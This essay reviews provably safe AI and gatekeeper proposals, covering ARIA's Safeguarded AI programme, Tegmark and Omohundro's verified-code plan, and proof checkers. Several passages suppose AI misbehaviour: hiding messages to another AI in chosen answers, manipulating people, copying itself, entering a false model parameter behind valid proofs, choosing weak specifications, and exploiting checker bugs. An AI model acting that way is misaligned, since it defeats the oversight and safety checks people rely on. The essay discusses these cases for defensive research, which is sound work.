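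Dickson uses the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the landing software fail, but no guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. He expects that any guarantee about the physical world will only cover a simplified and uncertain model of it.

Ammann agrees that a model is never a perfect picture, but replies that it only has to be accurate, not exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right without giving the temperature. Models can also leave out most of the detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. However, as she notes, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The framework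 is meant to provide something better than test results like the robot's wins.

Dickson also argues that we lack the data to predict what will happen to a body or a society, because we would need to know its present state in great detail. Ammann answers that this is true only for exact predictions. The tank proof illustrates her point. It covers every starting temperature within half a degree of the target, so nobody has to measure the exact one. But engineers still have to know that the tank starts in that range, and for a human body nobody knows which ranges would be enough.

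The most specific part of the argument concerns machines that make DNA to order, which Omohundro and Max Tegmark had proposed should be provably unable to make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a given piece of DNA is safe for humans, and said that would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Researchers don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

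Ammann thinks a cautious test could be much simpler. One could check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that the wider defence system she bases on this idea is too hard to build with today's technology. The test also wouldn't cover toxins, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

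Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to judge biology. A safety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more practical because it is an access-control problem, like the ones seL4 solves. But the board would then make all the biological judgments, with no proof that its list is correct.

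People are harder to model than proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. That works if the set can be fairly small. If a pedestrian might step out from behind any parked car at any moment, a car may have to stay still to be provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds had this kind of problem in mind when he commented under Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to claim useful overapproximations were feasible.

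Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to people who say the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AI systems they fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, good enough models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner has to predict only the path it chooses and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every path. The AI's model might also be as hard to understand as the AI itself.

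### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to show that the world model matches the world, instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would prefer them to spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where other people can check them. That is an advantage, but its size depends on what is being modelled. An engineer can measure the tank's coefficient in an afternoon by letting it cool, while no comparable experiment would reveal what a large network will do in every situation. The problem therefore becomes much easier when it moves from the network to the tank, but probably harder when it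 moves from a chatbot to the society that the chatbot talks to.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring a running system for anomalies is an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. The name "guaranteed safe" may be partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Another commenter, who works on the approach, considers it one imperfect layer of defence among several, and says that if people agree, the name is a misnomer.

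Dickson asks how a buyer could check that the machine they are buying is the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. In response, Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. That would help, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever made the hardware.

### Which AI systems a gatekeeper could cover

Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason about the weights of a large model, which is why the proofs concern the actions it proposes. She thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other fields that people already understand scientifically. She doesn't think it can produce a safe chatbot, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

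This is a big concession, since most people use frontier models by talking to them. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether it can work, but as necessary for AI in general when discussing why it matters. He adds that different advocates often make the two arguments.

Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. They would also let people use an AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly, perhaps because it could manipulate them or copy itself to other computers. She excludes AI systems so capable that they could discover and exploit new laws of physics.

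An AI like that might hide something in an answer that passes the check. For example, its choice among thousands of safe timetables for a power grid could encode a message to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so each use transmits at most one bit of information. If this is too strict, developers could instead limit how many acceptable answers the AI can choose from.

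The logic is sound, but few practical problems have exactly one right answer. A commenter with a background in program synthesis asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do under this restriction, and how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another reader suggested that people might be safe from manipulation if they received fewer than N bits from the AI, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

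### ARIA's original bet

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to disprove three claims that he thought discouraged people from trying:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world.
- Even if somebody could, it would not be economically competitive to train an AI that provably meets the specification.
- Even if it were competitive, nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI.

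The programme had one part for each claim. The first was to build languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second was to train, in simulation, a provably safe controller that outperformed uncertified ones. The third was to put a gatekeeper into real use. Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

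Dalrymple's larger, political aim was to get the main players to cooperate and use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. He guessed that people thought the approach would take 30 years of research and deliver about 3% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and nobody would agree to wait on those terms. In his simplified game-theory model, cooperation would become rational if a successful programme changed the perceived figures to 13 years and 6%. He thought the true figures might be 10 years and 20%. All of these figures were rough guesses, and the plan also needed the leading developers to be patient for about a decade.

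### The change of course

ARIA had planned to award a single nonprofit £18 million for the second part. It funded a first phase in which up to five teams could prepare full proposals, but cancelled the award shortly before they were due.

Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary commercial models, making a special team worth much less. He had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The £18 million went to the tools instead.

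The third part changed a few months later. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that it had nine research teams across the UK in April 2025. ARIA let the existing projects finish but dropped the next round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI that people choose to put behind it, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that the most dangerous models might never be openly available.

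Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann accepts that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to uncontained AI by having many AI agents write software and prove it correct.

The agency had a pressing reason to pick software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, reports that Anthropic's models had found thousands of security holes, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Attackers can use the same ability and need only one hole, while defenders have to find and fix them all. A proof can rule out a whole class of holes at once, as the HACMS vehicles had shown on a small scale.

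Software also largely avoids the world-model problem. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Its specification might be that no message gets through without valid credentials. The proof could cover every possible message, so nobody would have to predict what attackers will send. It would still need a model of the hardware and assumptions about the cryptography, but these are much easier to write down than a model of society.

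### What the money has produced

ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory alone, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. The goal is a common language in which people and AI systems can combine very different models, such as one of a power grid and one of an epidemic that changes the demand for electricity. One of the projects was Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page now lists as closed.

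This research produced an April 2026 paper by two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Two tanks illustrate the general idea. Suppose the adjustment to each tank is 0.2 times the other tank's temperature difference. The proof for the first tank assumes that the second stays within half a degree, which keeps the adjustment within 0.1, and concludes that the first stays within half a degree too. The proof for the second tank does the reverse. The proofs can rely on each other without being circular because, if both tanks start within the limit, neither can be the first to break it. Proofs about large systems need methods like this because checking every part together soon becomes too hard.

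On the applied side, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but none of the results ARIA has described so far is a working gatekeeper.

The cybersecurity work is newer. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks their output in each one. The first application deadline was in July 2026, so there has been little time for results. ARIA is still accepting proposals, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

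### The experiment that ARIA didn't run

ARIA cancelled both the attempt to train a provably safe controller and the next round of physical applications before either began, so two of Dalrymple's three claims are about as untested as they were in 2024. Its stated reasons were that AI was advancing faster than planned and that politics was going badly. Neither reason has much to do with whether one can prove things about a power grid, and neither amounts to an admission that the critics were right.

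The change counts against the original strategy. Even on Dalrymple's optimistic figures, gatekeepers needed ten years of research while frontier AI developers held back, and within two years ARIA had stopped expecting that. Hatfield-Dodds had called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. Another commenter thought this criticism unfair because the framework was less than a year old. The criticism is harder to dismiss now that the programme meant to provide the demonstration has postponed it. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

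ARIA has also moved towards verified software, an aim its critics never disputed. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favoured using AI to write such software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The evidence that this can work has become much stronger. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents produced machine-checked proofs about the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026). But success with software is little evidence that such proofs would work for power grids, and even less that they would work for people.

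One commenter on Ammann's 2025 post argued that better software security, however welcome, isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that an aligned AI is of little use if a hostile state can steal a copy and retrain it. Verified software can also help confine an AI agent, as seL4's partitions could. It would make it harder for a dangerous AI to do some kinds of harm, but it isn't a way to find out whether an AI is dangerous.

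Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until it was too late. So far the prediction about proofs looks right. In her letter, Ammann calls it "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system, and she plans to devote part of the programme to helping people write and check them.

That part matters because the AI agents that search for proofs will increasingly help to write the models too. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't detect that someone has written 0.8 for a tank whose true coefficient is 0.95. An AI trying to ruin the chemicals could enter the wrong number and still produce valid proofs. Ammann's plan assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being blindly trusted. According to the plan, how much they can do depends on how well aligned and reliable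 they are. It lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

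## Replacing the network with a verified program

ARIA's programme assumes that people will keep running powerful neural networks, with checks around them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro want people to stop deploying such networks for anything dangerous. A network would work out how to do a task, and people would then run an ordinary program that does the same task and comes with a proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) argues that if Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

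### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write a specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Networks are already better than people at step 1 for many tasks, because training can improve them gradually. By contrast, changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a network's advantage lies in learning, and they expect ordinary code to run a good algorithm at least as efficiently once someone has it.

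A readable program can replace a network that has learned a compact algorithm such as addition, but it is less clear that one can replace a network that has learned millions of small judgements. Stockfish's readable evaluation fell about 250 Elo points behind the network that replaced it, and a program that captured everything the network had learned might be just as hard to read as the network.

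People would keep control of step 2, with AI helping them avoid gaps. AI would do steps 3 and 4 and deliver "proof-carrying code", an idea that George Necula proposed in 1998. The recipient would run a small checker on the proof. For the proof language Metamath, the checker is only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro eventually want chips that refuse to run any code without such a proof.

They call this the only path to controllable AI, and base the claim on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This is true in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or check. So a system without a known proof may still be safe, although nobody can be certain that it is.

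### Extracting a program from a trained network

One way to get the program is to take it out of the network. In Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, Tegmark and his co-authors described MIPS, a method that turns small networks into Python code automatically. The networks read a list one item at a time and keep a memory, which is a short list of numbers:

new memory = f(old memory, next item)

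output = g(new memory)

Here f and g are small networks whose weights come from training. One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time from the right. MIPS handled it like this:

1. **Train.** Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. **Simplify.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so convert the weights to a tidier set and round any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
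3. **Find discrete states.** Record the memory over many examples. For addition, the recorded points form four tight clusters, so the memory holds two bits (zeros or ones).
4. **Fit a formula.** The network's behaviour now fits in a small table that gives the next state for each state and input. Find the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

The two bits turned out to be the latest digit of the answer and the carry. At each step, the extracted program uses the old carry and the two input digits. It sets the answer digit to 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two are. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it works from right to left, getting 0 and carrying 1 twice, then getting 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. The network learned this method, the same one children learn for adding in columns, from examples alone.

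In other tasks, the memory stores whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. For example, if it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can convert the values to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in all 30 of its failures, MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task. For example, MIPS could not extract a program for finding the largest number so far, or for checking whether brackets balance. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred to give a correct table, and sometimes the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states.

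Some of the extracted programs are also odd to read. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number in the list, and outputs 884 minus what is left. It is correct, and the odd style wouldn't affect a proof checker, but longer programs written this way would be hard for people to follow.

The researchers proved only the addition program correct, after translating it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof covers numbers of ten binary digits, and a computer could have shown the same thing by testing all of the roughly one million pairs. The method would be more valuable for programs with too many inputs to test.

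Later work has recovered mechanisms from transformers. For instance, OpenAI's 2025 circuit for closing a string would fit in a few lines of Python. But OpenAI offered its circuits as explanations of narrow behaviour, not as replacements for the models.

The averaging in OpenAI's bracket circuit fails on long lists, and a faithful Python program extracted from the circuit would fail in the same way. But anyone who tried to prove that the program closes every open bracket would be unable to, and could then fix it by replacing the average with a count, which is much easier than fixing the original network.

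### Asking a model for code and proof

The other way is to have a language model write the program directly, which Tegmark's group calls "vericoding". The model gets a formal specification and must produce both the code and a proof that a machine can check. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a user describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the model writes.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications from programming tests, earlier verification projects and the documentation of mathematical software. One is for the same job that MIPS extracted, adding two binary numbers. It requires that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output does too, and that

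value(output) = value(first input) + value(second input).

The model fills in the missing code and proof. A script rejects known ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false, which would make anything provable. The proof checker then runs, and the model receives any error messages and tries again. The model usually gets five attempts.

The specifications are written in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically if the programmer supplies hints. In Lean, the programmer has to guide the proof more closely.

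| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Tegmark quotes the first column of results in his talk, but someone using a single model would have got the results in the second. The figures in both columns are also higher than the rate at which the model did what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. On 62 harder tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, including the addition task, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

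Progress was already fast on an older, easier test, in which the code is provided and the model only has to help prove it correct. The best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Tegmark's figure of 96% for 2025 again combines several models.

The vericoding results come from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well out of date, although *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) still cited the results in May. Researchers have since built harder tests. *VeriContest* (2026) uses competitive-programming problems, and *Vero* (2026) uses whole software repositories.

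Complete projects give a better idea of what newer models can do. In March, Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described one (De Moura 2026, *Lean*). A general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura said people had not expected this to be possible yet. Tegmark's collaborators have also set out to verify Signal, the messaging app whose encryption code Google DeepMind's agents worked on in November.

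### Proofs with millions of lines

The largest machine-written proofs are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its Claude model produced a complete computer-checked proof in about eleven days in August 2026. A team of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the agents' platform. Anthropic reports that the agents generated about six billion tokens of text.

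In October the company Axiom Math went further with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 notable problems in the published record. The most serious was in an argument for one of the main intermediate results, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a way around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

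Both proofs are far longer than seL4's, which has 200,000 lines. Lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent, and AI may write longer proofs than necessary, but proof length no longer looks like the main obstacle to verifying software.

In these two projects, mathematicians had already found the arguments, over decades in the case of the groups, so the agents mainly had to make them precise and repair the gaps. The agents also knew that the theorems were true. With a new program, the AI has to find the argument itself, and the program may be wrong. The zlib project is closer to that situation, but much smaller.

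### How far to trust the checker

Nobody could read 43 million lines, but a reliable checker makes that unnecessary. The checker is the strongest part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case because it works even if a hostile AI wrote the proof. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

The proof checker must also be correct. On 25 July 2026 the programmer Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they published a fix within an hour of the formal bug report.

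Running a second, independent checker would have caught this proof. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that one proof could exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once, and Kumar demonstrated this with a bug in the second checker that its developers had only just fixed. An AI that searches hard enough for a proof may find a bug in the checker instead of a valid proof. That is a good reason to prefer a checker as small as the 300-line Metamath one for anything dangerous, even if it is less convenient than Lean.

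A proof also depends on the software that runs the verified program. The blog kirancodes.me describes a Claude agent that spent a weekend attacking the verified compression program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. As with seL4, the errors were in the unproved parts: a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash an unverified archive reader.

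### A valid proof of a useless program

A perfect checker can't tell whether the specification is what people wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It had two conditions:

- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements to violate either condition. If a pharmacy used such a program to compare a patient's medicines with a list of recalled drugs, it would never report a match, even though it had a valid proof of correctness.

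The specification doesn't require every element that is in both lists to appear in the result. Automated testing found this gap by checking whether the specification rejects wrong answers. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], but the specification also accepts [2].

Simpler checks would have missed the problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites a system called AxDafny, which looks for missing conditions and conditions that are always true. The two conditions above are present and rule out some wrong answers, such as [7].

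The compression program has a similar issue. One of its central guarantees is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet that guarantee. Here the gap is easy to notice because the files wouldn't get any smaller.

Mathematicians face the same problem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Just stating the theorem about finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it.

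That reasoning works much less well for software. A careless change to a true theorem often makes it false, and then the proof fails. But leaving a condition out of a program's specification makes the proof easier, so a successful proof is not evidence that the specification is complete. An AI rewarded for finished proofs would have an incentive to choose weak specifications if it could.

Lahiri's remedy is to involve the user, since only the user knows what the program is for. A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. However, the tasks were small, and the method works only if the user recognises the right answer.

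### Which tasks have a specification

Some valuable tasks clearly have exact definitions of a right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, or that an encrypted message stays secret. Sorting, compression and arithmetic also have exact definitions, and so do many scientific calculations once people have agreed on the equations.

For other tasks, people can write the specification but can't realistically prove that a program meets it. In chess, "Play a move that doesn't turn a won position into a lost one" is an exact requirement, but proving that a program always satisfies it might require solving much of the game. Proving that the program makes only legal moves is feasible, but wouldn't show how well it plays.

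Some tasks have no adequate specification at all. Tegmark and Omohundro list translation, image generation and chatbots as areas where learned systems beat anything people know how to code. Nobody can define a good translation precisely enough for a proof. This plan therefore often has least to offer for the tasks where people most need neural networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that safety needs only narrower specifications. A translation program could come with a proof that it never sends text to anyone else, even if nobody can prove that its translations are good. But isolation like seL4's can enforce that rule on a network just as well, so the network would not need to be replaced. Some of their other requirements are much harder to write down. They say an organisation could require its AI never to lie or invent a bioweapon, but a proof would need exact definitions of lying and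 a bioweapon.

### Whether smarter networks are easier to extract from

Tegmark conjectures that "the extractable fraction of the knowledge of a neural network grows with intelligence". He points out that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. If the trend continues, a superintelligence could turn most of what it knows into programs, and networks would become easier to replace as they became more powerful.

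Recent AI systems provide some evidence for this. People can read the 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI's AI discovered, and could run it without the AI. Five years ago, no model could have made or explained such a discovery. Better models also write longer programs and proofs, so the amount they can export is growing.

The conjecture, though, is about the fraction of its skills that a network can express as code, and that fraction could shrink while the amount grows if the network gains other skills faster. People can write down the rules of grammar much more easily than how they recognise a friend's face, and Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years writing down common sense without finishing. The comparison between cats and people also has only two data points, and people differ from cats in having language as well as greater intelligence.

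Researchers could test the conjecture by asking successive models to write the best translation program they can without using a neural network, then comparing the program's translations with the model's own. If the conjecture is right, the gap in quality should close as the models improve. The same test would work for recognising images or judging chess positions. Until somebody does this across many tasks, the conjecture is a hope based on a plausible analogy.

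Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a timing problem. An AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn all of its own knowledge into code, so the method might start to work only after people have built the kind of AI it is supposed to make safe. They suggest that a different AI could extract the knowledge by examining the first one's weights, as MIPS did on a tiny scale. But that depends on research into how networks work internally, which has advanced much more slowly than AI's ability to write proofs.

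Even if extraction worked, somebody would have to run the original network to make each discovery, because the program extracted for 3-SAT can't invent the next algorithm. Tegmark's plan could keep the network away from rockets and power grids, but the developers would still need another way to control it inside the laboratory.
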